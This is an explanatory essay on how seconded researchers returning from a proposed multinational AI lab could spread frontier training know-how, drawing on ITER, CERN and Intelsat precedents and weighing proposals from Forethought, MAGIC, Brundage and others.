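# Researchers Who Leave a Multinational AI Lab and Take Its Training Know-How Home

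## How a joint AI lab would be staffed and what its researchers would learn

A joint AI lab is one that several states fund and govern together to build advanced AI. Such labs exist mainly as proposals, which borrow from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, or from Intelsat, the satellite organisation that a group of governments founded in 1964. Member governments would lend the lab some of their own researchers, who would eventually return home. The know-how they took with them would depend on the terms of the loan and on what they had learned from the work.

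States could have several aims in building a joint AI lab. They might want a lead over everyone outside the coalition, as in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), or to share a cost that none of them can bear alone. Safety is another aim, and *Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, puts trustworthy systems first. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want middle-sized economies to catch up with the United States and China. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, lists as an open question whether the lab would start from scratch or build on existing companies, and that choice would largely determine who would work there.

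### Who works there, and who expects them back

Permanent staff are employed by the joint lab itself and have no other employer to return to, though their contracts may be fixed-term. ITER, the fusion reactor that seven members, including China, Russia and the United States, are building in southern France, is the best guide to scale. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), limits each appointment to five years, though ITER does renew contracts. According to the ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026), it had 1,092 staff at the end of 2025, and 60 people left during the year.

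A secondee is on loan from a home employer, perhaps a ministry or a national laboratory, that expects the person back when a fixed term ends. ITER has only five formally seconded staff, but its 219 "project associates" are effectively secondees. Under the rules in Frentz (2023), *ITER Project Associates*, the home institute continues to employ the associate throughout. The loan lasts up to four years, with a possible two more, and ITER's members intend to apply the knowledge gained to fusion work on their own territory. JET, an earlier European fusion machine, took secondees for at least four weeks and normally no more than four years, under the rules of EFDA, the European agreement that covered its scientific work. CERN's arrangement is looser. *The Human Capital Accumulation at Research Infrastructures* (2025) describes visiting scientists who come for limited periods and also work on their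 CERN projects at their home institutes. They can therefore take what they learn home long before the project ends.

Forethought proposes that the joint project hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development. Each company's engineers would remain its employees, so it would keep them and everything they learned when the contract ended. In a sense, so would the country where the company is based. Large joint projects normally use contractors, and FuseNet's *ITER Organization* reports that ITER has about 500.

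ITER's treaty forbids staff to take instructions from any government, and Frentz's rules bind the associates in the same way, even after their assignment ends. This protects the independence of their work for ITER but does not stop them from returning to a national fusion programme, which is the purpose of the loan.

Consider, in round numbers, a hypothetical joint AI lab with 1,000 staff, of whom 300 are secondees on three-year terms. If arrivals are evenly spread, 100 secondees go home each year and are replaced, so in ten years the lab sends home as many people as it employs at any one time. The lab would rely more on loaned staff than ITER does, where associates make up about a sixth of staff and associates combined. At ITER's turnover rate, about 38 of the other 700 would also leave each year, including people who retire. Most of the returning secondees could go to one keen member state.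 At ITER, India supplies 152 of the 219 associates but only 19 of the direct staff.

### What a training run teaches

The leading AI companies publish little about how they train their models. Abecassis and colleagues point out that these companies rely more on trade secrets than on patents. The K2 Team (2026), at a university in Abu Dhabi, provides a much fuller record in *K2-Horizon*, which released six models together with their data, code and training logs. The largest has 375 billion parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from 15.1 trillion tokens of text. The best closed models are stronger, but the steps in training them are much the same.

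The work begins with data. The K2 Team combined web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers with about ten trillion tokens of synthetic text. Partway through the largest run, it raised the share of web text and replaced some source code with worked reasoning about code. Researchers learn at this stage which kinds of data help and which flaws do harm. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on another model, engineers traced two early disturbances to stretches of data with very little variety, such as one repeated token. They also found duplicates that their own sorting method had placed at the same point in every block of data. Removing the duplicates was awkward, so they left them in and accepted 16 regular dips in the training curve in each phase.

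Testing every setting on the full model would take too much computing, so researchers test settings on small models first. One such setting is the batch, the amount of text the model reads before each adjustment of its weights. The K2 Team had planned on about 67 million tokens, close to what the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for a similar volume of text. Trials at three small model sizes suggested that half as much would be better, because it cut the training loss, a measure of the model's errors, by between 2.7 and 5.1 per cent. On text held back for checking, the gain was about 1 per cent or less, and at one of the three sizes the result was very slightly worse. The team still halved the batch. A researcher who sat through that decision has learned which batch size to use and something about how much evidence is enough to justify a change.

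Small trials are useful only if their results carry over to the large model. The K2 Team fitted a rule that ties the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the weights) to the size of the model, and chose its data mixture based on predicted test scores at full scale. Four of the models, the largest nearly ten times the size of the smallest, then followed almost the same loss curve when plotted on a common scale. People who have watched several such predictions succeed or fail can better judge when to trust the next one.

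Large runs still go wrong, usually because of a loss spike, in which the error suddenly jumps instead of falling smoothly. The K2 Team's software saved a copy of the model about every 250 steps, and the standard remedy was to resume from the latest copy. On the largest model, the team had to go back further than that 40 times. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from just before the jump, but five of the six attempts that reached the same point spiked again. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past it. New spikes then appeared a little further on, and at one place the run restarted more than forty times from the same copy before going back further solved the problem. The team had deliberately set no limit on these restarts, because repeated failure at one step signals that an engineer should decide how far to go back.

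DeepSeek's engineers found that loss spikes recurred after they returned to an earlier checkpoint. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two techniques that did work. One changes the timing of updates in the part of the model that sends each token to specialised sub-networks, and the other keeps certain internal values between -10 and 10. Engineers often have remedies like these without a firm explanation. According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), the remedies in use address different possible sources of instability and do not necessarily reveal which one is responsible.

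A frontier training run has to keep thousands of chips working. The K2 Team expected hardware faults and had software that relaunched the run after each one. Its engineers also had to divide the model among the chips, and every way of doing so saves memory but adds traffic between chips or time spent waiting. They avoided one common method, which assigns successive layers of the model to successive chips, because it had left chips idle for too long on their previous model.

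Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, a checking program scores the results, and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, for fields such as search and scientific reasoning, and merged them into one. The order of training mattered a good deal for smaller models. The recipe for mathematics made the smallest model's output less varied, which the team avoided by alternating mathematics with coding. For two others, coding training worked better after mathematics training.

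Researchers evaluate the model throughout training, and interpreting the results takes some experience. At one checkpoint of the 3.7-billion-parameter model, the scores on two standard tests fell by about 28 and 15 points, although the loss looked normal. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint, but a team that had never seen this might well have stopped the run.

### Files, algorithmic secrets and tacit knowledge

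Some of the know-how in these steps is stored in files containing the weights, code and data. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, even if they don't understand how the lab made it.

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that a person can state in words or code and that makes training cheaper or better. DeepSeek's limit of ten would have been one if the company had not published it. A competent engineer can hear it in one sentence and try it the same day.

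The rest is tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes this as knowledge embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. Their fuller definition, quoted in Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007), is knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People pass it on mainly by working together. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of recognizing a friend's face among a thousand without being able to say how. Similarly, an engineer may look at a loss curve and feel that going back 500 steps will not be enough, without being able to explain why.

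Knowledge that has not been put into words differs from knowledge that cannot be. The sociologist Harry Collins, known for a study of how laboratories learned from one another to build a laser, drew this distinction in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), which sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by the reason it stays unspoken.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't, because they want to keep it to themselves or don't realise that someone else needs it. Carrigan gives an example from Iran, where uranium centrifuges kept destroying themselves until engineers found that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the machines. An instruction to wear gloves would have saved them some weeks. Mellum2's 16 dips are an equivalent in AI. A newcomer could spend days looking for the cause, whereas a colleague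 at the next desk would say to ignore them. Once somebody writes such a thing down, it becomes an ordinary fact or, if the lab keeps it private, an algorithmic secret.

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like the ability to ride a bicycle. It matters a great deal to a machinist or a surgeon. Training a model is keyboard work, and there is no obvious example of important somatic knowledge in it.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Collins mainly meant language and custom, which people keep up only by living among others who practise them, but a laboratory has something similar on a small scale. When a run fails, the cause may lie in the data, the settings or a broken chip, and different people know each of these well. They also know whom to call at night and whose hunches are usually right. A secondee who goes home alone takes only part of this knowledge and leaves behind the colleagues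 who made it useful.

### What security measures can reach

Access controls determine who can open a file or log in to a cluster. Device searches are meant to catch copies leaving the building, and need-to-know rules limit each person to the information their job requires. How effective these measures are depends on the form the know-how takes.

| | Access controls | Device searches | Need-to-know rules |
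|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithmic secrets | Written copies only | Written copies only | Yes, for staff who do not work on the method |
| One person's tacit knowledge | No | No | Only by keeping the person off the work |
| A team's tacit knowledge | No | No | In part, by limiting how much of the team's work each person sees |

Files are easier to protect than knowledge, partly because they are large. The final weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes. Anyone taking them would have to use a device or a network, and a lab can monitor both. If the technology allows, Forethought would also encrypt the weights and distribute the parts among the founding members, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of those members agreed. These measures can't stop a secondee from leaving with a detail they remember, such as a limit of ten.

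Need-to-know rules limit what a person learns in the first place. CFG proposes something similar for its lab, with sensitive programmes in an upper security tier that admits very few outside partners. A secondee working outside that tier might never hear of a given method. But an engineer who decides how far to roll back a failing training run has to see the loss curve, know what changed in the data and remember what the team tried last time. If the lab keeps a secondee away from that job, it loses the help it borrowed the person for.

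Vetting is a further measure, meant to catch employees who steal or spy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that governments sponsor security clearances for AI companies and share intelligence on insider threats with them, and that the companies employ their own security officers. But a secondee who serves three years, hands in the laptop and goes back to a ministry has done nothing wrong. This is ordinary at ITER, where departing associates must return all the materials ITER gave them, and the members count on them to use what they learned.

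## The case that returning researchers defeat the purpose of a joint lab

ITER's members want their people to come home and use what they have learned. Some joint AI labs would have nearly the opposite aim of keeping the most advanced AI in one place, and each secondee who joined a home programme would set that aim back a little. On this view, as more secondees did so, the lab would eventually have trained its own competitors.

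The first EA Forum comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a report from Forethought, raised this kind of objection. The report offers Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match the best people at practically any mental work with economic value. The commenter on the forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, had an intuition that preventing diffusion from a multilateral project would be "hard, if not impossible", and that this alone could defeat the idea even if several other arguments for it were strong. The commenter had searched the report for keywords without reading it through, and asked for a paragraph or two on the problem, which Forethought had left for future work.

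Intelsat's history gives the objection some support. The organisation shared all its technical information, as Rose Hadshar of Forethought acknowledged in a reply that suggested ways to limit the loss. According to Forethought's Intelsat report, it was competing with domestic satellite systems by the 1970s and with regional ones by the 1980s. This is an awkward precedent for a project meant to have no rivals, though it doesn't prove that the sharing caused the competition.

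The comment was about diffusion in general, including theft. Returning staff are a harder case because most proposals call for security that protects files. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a five-level scale from the research institute RAND for protecting advanced models. The top level should withstand state operations with more than 1,000 hackers, spies and other specialists. Sella Nevo, the scale's lead author, told AI Frontiers that most work in a lab would not require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Most secondees could therefore spend three years learning to train frontier models without direct access to the weights that the top level protects. Cutting secondees off from the outside world, as the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos did with its scientists, would stop them from sharing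 what they learned only until their secondments ended.

### Why some designs depend on having no rivals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design, in which a consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute. The suggested limit is 10^24 floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. Signatory states would make cloud companies refuse larger training runs and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

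Their reason is that a model may improve rapidly during training, before any auditor sees the finished product. Somebody therefore has to watch every large run and be able to stop it, which they think requires a single developer. A second frontier lab would defeat the scheme, even if its staff were careful, because nobody at MAGIC could stop its training runs.

MAGIC would share benefits such as new medicines with all its members, but it would vet its research before showing it to outside researchers, including those from member states. Its scientists would risk prison for disclosing secrets, and non-competes would keep them out of similar AI projects after they left. The non-competes are hard to reconcile with secondment, because the home employer usually wants the researcher back for related work. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that broad membership may weaken security. They suggest that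 many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. Fewer secondees could then take know-how home, but most members would give up frontier AI without having their own people inside the lab.

Forethought's later proposal for an international project also centres on a monopoly on AGI development, whether in law or in practice. Forethought thinks most of the gains depend on that monopoly and on preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

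Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, wants companies and countries to merge their frontier efforts into one highly secure civilian project, while smaller AI projects continue outside it. He points out that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher can now each help only one developer, and perhaps not the one with the most capable models. The developers are also so closely matched that none can easily slow down. He thinks a very large lead would be enough, because the joint project could then take its time over safety, and a small competitor that ignored safety altogether still wouldn't catch up.

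Brundage wants a joint project, and so do Hausenloy and colleagues. According to the objection, their reasons for wanting one are also reasons not to staff it with people on loan. The objection is much weaker against a lab meant to help middle-sized economies catch up, because such a lab doesn't need to stay ahead of its members.

### From a lead to a new race

The argument has five steps:

1. The joint lab is valuable because it is well ahead of every other programme.
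2. That lead rests partly on know-how.
3. Secondees learn the know-how and take it home.
4. Home programmes use it to close the gap.
5. The members race one another again, with better-trained people than they had before.

A lead is valuable because it gives the joint lab time to study safety problems. Suppose the lab is twelve months ahead when its engineers find a dangerous fault in a new model. They could stop for six months to study it and still be in front. If a home programme were only three months behind, the lab would lose its lead during the same pause, and some of its governors would want to press on. Brundage accepts that the project could slow down for only a limited time, which depends on how many developers there are outside it and how competent they are. Every returning secondee could make those outside developers more competent.

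Brundage expects much of the joint lab's lead to come from compute, but he also counts engineering talent and algorithmic secrets. He has noticed that one AI company's publications fairly often surprise people at the others, which suggests that each company knows things its competitors don't and that a merged project could gain by combining them. Pooling this knowledge would also make people who leave more valuable to their next employer. An engineer who changes companies today takes one company's methods, while a secondee might go home with the best methods of several. Brundage would try dividing the secrets among teams to limit the damage from any one defector, though he worries that too much division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

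The number of people involved would soon be large. The example lab of 1,000 staff sends home 100 secondees a year, each after a three-year term. After six years of steady operation there would be 600 former secondees, twice as many as the lab has at any one time, with 1,800 years of experience at the lab between them. About 230 other staff would also have left, some of them to retire. (A new lab that took in 100 secondees a year from its opening day would have sent home only 300 after six years, because nobody would finish a term in the first three.)

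If one member supplied secondees in the same proportion as India supplies project associates to ITER, more than 400 of the 600 would be in that country. A person who leaves alone takes only part of what a team knows, but that is less reassuring when so many colleagues go to the same country. Forty people who had worked together at the joint lab could work together again in one national laboratory, already knowing whose hunches to trust.

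A member would also be better placed than an outsider. Brundage expects his project to absorb ideas from around the world and release only some of them. A country that stayed out would have to rely on its own researchers and whatever it could steal. A member that lent researchers to the project would receive much of the same knowledge without stealing it, under the terms of the loan.

A home programme would still need compute, and MAGIC's designers rely on that. But they admit that better algorithms could undermine a compute limit, and secondees learn such algorithms at the lab. If the lab found a way to get the same ability from a fifth of the compute, a model that used to take 4 × 10^24 operations, four times MAGIC's limit, would take only 0.8 × 10^24. A home programme whose staff knew the method could then train that model legally. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time,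 but this helps only if the officials who set it learn of new methods before home programmes use them.

How much this matters depends on whether the danger comes from relative or absolute ability, a question Brundage raises and leaves partly open. If the main danger is that someone overtakes the joint lab, a home programme with good methods and few chips may be tolerable, since the lab would have the same methods and far more compute. If the danger is that someone reaches a fixed level, such as the ability to design new biological weapons, a programme two years behind will still reach it, and returnees will have helped it do so sooner. Brundage doubts that relative compute will ever stop mattering, but he suspects that some abilities are dangerous however far behind the leader a programme is, which would make the objection more serious.

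Restricting the lab to safety research wouldn't remove the problem. One of MAGIC's ideas is to reach a given level of ability with smaller models, whose workings are easier to keep within bounds. Its designers warn that anyone who applied the same techniques to the largest models could make them much more powerful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points to a similar risk in testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because the tests involve sensitive security information that could leak to the partners.

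Once home programmes had caught up, the members would be competing again, and more of them might be serious competitors than before, because a country that had never trained a frontier model could now have dozens of people who had. Brundage also worries that a member with a secret AI project might use its votes to slow the joint lab down while its own project caught up. Former secondees would make this easier, because they could tell their government roughly how far ahead the lab was and which delays would hurt it most.

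### Why members would suspect one another

All this could happen even if no member wanted a race. Each government would know that the others could put their former secondees to work on a frontier model, but it couldn't be sure whether they were doing so. A government that waited to find out might fall behind.

Small suspicions add up when a lab has many partners. Suppose the lab has ten members, and each thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that any given partner is running a secret programme. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the other nine is doing so is 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37 per cent. Suppose also that being left behind would be ten times as bad for a country as the burden of running a small programme of its own, and that such a programme would reliably prevent it. The programme would then be worth running whenever the chance that some partner already had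 one was above 10 per cent. On these invented but not outlandish figures, all ten members would start a programme as a precaution, which would make their suspicions of each other correct.

Governments would find it hard to reassure their partners, because people are harder to monitor than data centres. Brundage suggests that AI could help to detect rogue projects by analysing public information, including signs that some scientists have stopped publishing. But returning researchers would have a good reason not to publish, since the joint lab would presumably forbid them to reveal its methods. To outsiders, a researcher obeying that rule would look much like one working secretly for a home programme. Partners would also know that even a government that had put its returning researchers to work on hospital software could move them to a frontier project later.

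Some members might be willing to keep their returnees away from frontier work if everyone else did the same. Brundage proposes using conditional commitments, promises that take effect only once enough others have made them, to get a joint project started. A similar promise about returnees could help these members if there were a way to check that everyone kept it. It would do little to restrain a government that wanted to be first whatever the others did.

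### The premises behind the argument

Several steps in the argument rest on factual claims that could be wrong. One is that a single returnee, or the group one country could assemble, knows enough to save a home programme months of work. If most of the ability to train a frontier model lies in large teams and their software, even 600 former secondees scattered across ten countries might make little difference. Another is that the know-how stays useful long enough. A secondee who goes home with last year's methods, and needs another year to find colleagues and chips, may be of little help in competing with a lab that has since improved its own.

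The argument also assumes that the home programme has enough compute to use what returning researchers know, which is probably least likely to be true for the small members that would gain most from trained people. It further assumes that non-competes and secrecy duties won't hold once researchers work for their own government again, and that the lab can't organise its work so that secondees contribute a lot while learning little that matters.

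Finally, the argument requires that the joint lab spread more know-how than would have spread without it. Brundage complains that AI companies already find it hard to keep secrets because so many people move between companies and countries. By one count that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come originally from China, and some of those who work abroad may go home whether or not anyone builds a joint lab. The know-how that the 600 former secondees take home therefore counts against the lab only where their countries would not have learned it anyway from people leaving private companies.

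## The case that the loss can be limited

Defenders of a joint lab can accept that returning researchers will spread its methods and still argue that the lab can serve its purpose. It only has to stay ahead during the months or years when the most dangerous systems first become possible, so it doesn't have to keep its methods secret forever. Until then, it may be enough to slow the spread of know-how and ensure that the people who have it have no rival programme to use it in.

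### The reply to the forum comment

In her reply to the EA Forum comment, Rose Hadshar suggested several ways to limit diffusion, but added that some diffusion might be good because it would reduce the concentration of power.

One way to limit the loss is to admit fewer member countries. This reduces the number of countries that secondees go home to, but not the number of secondees. If the example lab's 600 former secondees were split equally among thirty members, each country would have 20. With nine members, each would have about 67, enough for a serious team. But the founders of a small group can choose partners they trust. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* raises the possibility of giving a few founding members full technical access and the rest more limited access. The lab could apply this to staff by keeping the other members' secondees off the most sensitive work,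 but those members would then gain less from lending them.

Hadshar would also attach security conditions. Companies working for the project would need strong information security, members would forbid frontier development without it, and their governments would help domestic developers reach the standard of a state agency. These conditions would make it harder for a country outside the coalition to steal the lab's methods from a member's home programme, but they would not stop a secondee from using the methods there. The know-how might then spread only among members, which would satisfy a coalition worried about outsiders but not one trying to prevent a race among its own members.

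The project could also share less than Intelsat did. For instance, it could give each founder only an encrypted piece of the weights, though this would protect the model but not the know-how behind it.

Hadshar's most important argument is that membership removes a country's reason to develop frontier AI on its own. A member already has a stake in the best system, and building a second one would be expensive. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, far longer than a joint AI lab might need, although its members eventually built their own satellite systems.

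Weakening the motive for a secret programme may not be enough if members distrust one another. In the earlier example of ten members, each put the chance that some partner had a secret programme at 37 per cent, above the 10 per cent that justified starting its own as a precaution. If the benefits of membership halved the harm of being left behind, the threshold would rise to 20 per cent and all ten would still start programmes. Inspections could achieve more. If they cut the suspicion of each partner from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of the nine had a secret programme would fall to about 9 per cent, just under the original threshold.

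### Forethought's bar on rival training

The design that Forethought published in January 2026 adds a legal bar. The founding members would be the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Companies could too, but they would get no votes.

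Each founder's votes would depend on its investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent, enough to win any ordinary vote, while the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Major decisions, such as which company to hire or when to release a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes. The main proposal also requires the consent of two thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in its appendix omits this condition. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over relatively few decisions and leaving daily control to the United States. This arrangement may make the project easier to agree on, but it weakens Hadshar's argument about motives, because a founder with about 2 per cent of the votes might well want its own programme as insurance.

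The contracted developers would do training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The switches and the division of the encrypted weights are mainly meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had built AGI.

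Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval. They would also accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining any meaningful ability to automate AI research. The project could change the limit as methods improved. Non-member countries that kept to the limit and committed no aggression against members would be "in good standing". They would receive a share of the profits, paid access to some models and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

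The threat to cut off trade depends on who controls the chips. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a coalition of governments could include the entire chip supply chain and would face fewer potential adversaries than a single country. But Forethought would leave Taiwan out of the founding members, in the hope of making China more willing to join. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The threat would therefore be much weaker if Taiwan stayed out.

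Even a short monopoly of the kind Forethought seeks would give the developer "breathing space" during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and their abilities rise very quickly. Forethought thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. With no rival close behind, the developer could also develop safer uses first, ban some dangerous ones and protect its weights more easily.

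### What a returning researcher could still do

If the ban holds, a secondee who has learned to manage the largest training runs goes home to a country that is not allowed to attempt one. But a home programme could lawfully use more than 300 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025. Scher and colleagues put that model's compute at 3 × 10^24 operations. Returnees could therefore keep up their skills by working on substantial models. Forethought might not object, since another note in its series proposes restricting only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research.

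The joint lab could stay ahead even if returnees told the home programme everything. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year as methods improve. Suppose the lab trains a model with 10^28 operations while a home programme stays at the limit of 10^27. To match that model, the home programme needs methods ten times as efficient as those the lab used, which at this rate arrive after about 2.1 years, even if returnees keep it fully up to date. If its methods were a year behind the lab's, the gap would be 3.1 years, so in this example returnees shorten the lab's lead by a year and its advantage in compute preserves the rest.

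Faster progress would shrink that advantage. Forethought considers a scenario in which methods become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. If returnees kept the home programme up to date at that pace, a tenfold advantage in compute would be worth only about ten weeks of progress. A single idea can also make a large difference. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A secondee could easily take such an idea home. The limit therefore protects the lab's relative position better than it prevents dangerous abilities from spreading.

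### What the draft treaty leaves out

Forethought's draft treaty mostly concerns models. It defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal, even with a state-level cyberattack, or realistically make unsafe. The project would own the intellectual property in its work, including the models, and could transfer those rights to a company only by a two-thirds vote.

The draft has no clause limiting where departing staff may work or what they may teach, or giving the project a right to know where they have gone. Owning the intellectual property might help the project act against someone who copied its code, but it can't recover tacit knowledge. The omission may not be deliberate, since Forethought published the proposal as work in progress and has no plans to take it further.

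The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute focuses much more on people. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, instead of moving that work into a joint lab. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The United States and China would interview researchers who had previously done such work, and an international body would monitor their employment. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. If so, a joint lab could easily keep a register of 600 former secondees.

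But a register is more useful under a ban on the research itself. Under Forethought's rules, returnees could lawfully join a home AI programme, so partners would learn little from knowing who employed them. Partners would need to know which models the programme was training and how much compute it used, which would require inspecting its data centres.

### Leaving the treaty with a trained team

A ban on rival training restrains a member only while it stays in the treaty and obeys it. Former secondees could make leaving the treaty more attractive, because their government would have a team ready to start work.

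Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause either. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke (2026) quotes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a state can withdraw from a treaty that lacks such a clause only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A determined government might leave anyway. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, though many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal.

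How much time a trained team saves depends on what else the country needs. Suppose a government leaving the treaty would take 12 months to build a large data centre and 18 months to train a team from scratch, and could do both at once. With former secondees, it could start its first big training run six months sooner, because it would still have to wait for the data centre. If it already had the data centre, they would save the full 18 months. A member of Forethought's project could well have one, since one benefit of joining is the right to buy frontier chips.

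Finke recommends a notice period of four months for an agreement to limit AI, so that members can leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that has suddenly acquired enough chips. Four months is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. It would give partners very little warning if the departing member had its own chips and a trained team.

Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice. Under international supervision, it would also have to give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack the facilities. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for such demands on a departing country.

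The best answer for defenders of a joint lab is probably to let a departing member keep its people but not its chips. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar idea in a scenario where all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and governments accept "mutually assured compute destruction". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if the deal broke down, rivals would use kill switches to destroy the computing capacity added since the deal began. If that arrangement could work when everybody knew the methods, it could also work when a few hundred returnees did.

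Forethought's kill switches would have to cover the large clusters that members bought for themselves as well as the project's own data centres, and members would have to let their partners control the switches. A country that left would then have skilled people but would have to replace its chips, possibly while the chip-producing members refused to supply any. If that took a year, the joint lab would still have time for a long safety pause.

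This protection would weaken over time. Kokotajlo's switches would not cover chips installed before the deal, and every improvement in methods would let a departing member do more with whatever chips it had left. If methods improved threefold each year, then after two years the member could train a given model on a cluster a ninth the size required today, provided that recent returnees had brought the new methods home.

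## The case that spreading skills is a reason to have a joint lab

One of the most useful things a country with no frontier AI of its own gets from a joint lab may be a researcher who comes home knowing how to train a large model. Some advocates of a "CERN for AI" count this among the reasons to build one. In their view, member countries are paying for know-how that researchers can take home, so a lab that prevented this would be failing them.

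### The CERN argument

Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954, when many of Europe's best scientists were leaving for the United States and no European country could match the superpowers alone. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, see a similar problem in AI today. In an article for the news site Science|Business, they list six attributes that made CERN successful. One is that scientists come from all over Europe for a time and then return to their institutions, research groups and companies. They consider this a very effective way to transfer knowledge and think it benefits every member state.

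The home employer temporarily lends the lab a researcher, who works with specialists and equipment the employer could never afford. The researcher returns with new skills and some colleagues abroad to call when a training run fails. Students and co-workers then learn by working alongside the returnee. Because tacit knowledge spreads mainly this way, members would gain from lending people even if the lab published all its papers and code. Non-members could download these but would have no returnees to learn from.

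Hoos and Irgens also attribute CERN's success to its concentration in one place, which makes it harder to spread skills because good researchers aren't teaching at home while they are at the lab. In *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report from CFG, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues propose a single hub for staff and one to five separate computing sites. They hope that better resources will persuade more researchers to work in Europe. By their figures, only 71 per cent of those who went to graduate school in Europe still work there, and more than 13 per cent leave for the United States.

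Experience at a joint lab would make those researchers more attractive to American companies. If returning secondees left at the same rate, about 13 of the 100 who go home from the example lab each year would end up in the United States, and the members would have paid to train their competitors' staff.

Hoos and Irgens do not discuss how much the lab should publish or how it should protect its work. Juijn and colleagues want openness "where responsible" and security "where necessary", with an approach to open source that can change with the technology. CFG's later blueprint divides the lab's work accordingly. Programme directors would work openly with universities and companies, while in-house teams would do the work that needed tighter security or very close collaboration. The first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada, and tiers of membership could protect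 sensitive technology if others joined later.

A university researcher on one of the open programmes could teach everything they learned there, while someone from an in-house team might have more valuable skills but less freedom to pass them on. The CERN argument therefore applies only partly to CFG's lab, and it is weakest for the people whose skills home programmes would want most.

Abecassis, Hoos and 27 colleagues are more concerned with attracting researchers. They think a frontier developer needs a critical mass of leading researchers, and suggest that Meta struggled partly because it lacked one, despite having plenty of compute and data. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. A group of middle-sized economies might "call home" many of them with high salaries and an inspiring project. The figure of 87 probably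 overstates the opportunity, because it includes people who left long ago and may not want to return. But for those who do, a joint lab could be a first step home. An engineer might leave a Californian company for the lab, then move a few years later to a university in their home country.

### What Intelsat shared

Unlike CERN, Intelsat had a product to sell, but its 1964 agreements still gave members that invested in the system free access to all its inventions, technical data and information, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. These members also received satellite service, a return on their capital and the right to run their own ground stations. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to the national investment if their price and quality were competitive. Access to the technology was one of the main attractions for the European members.

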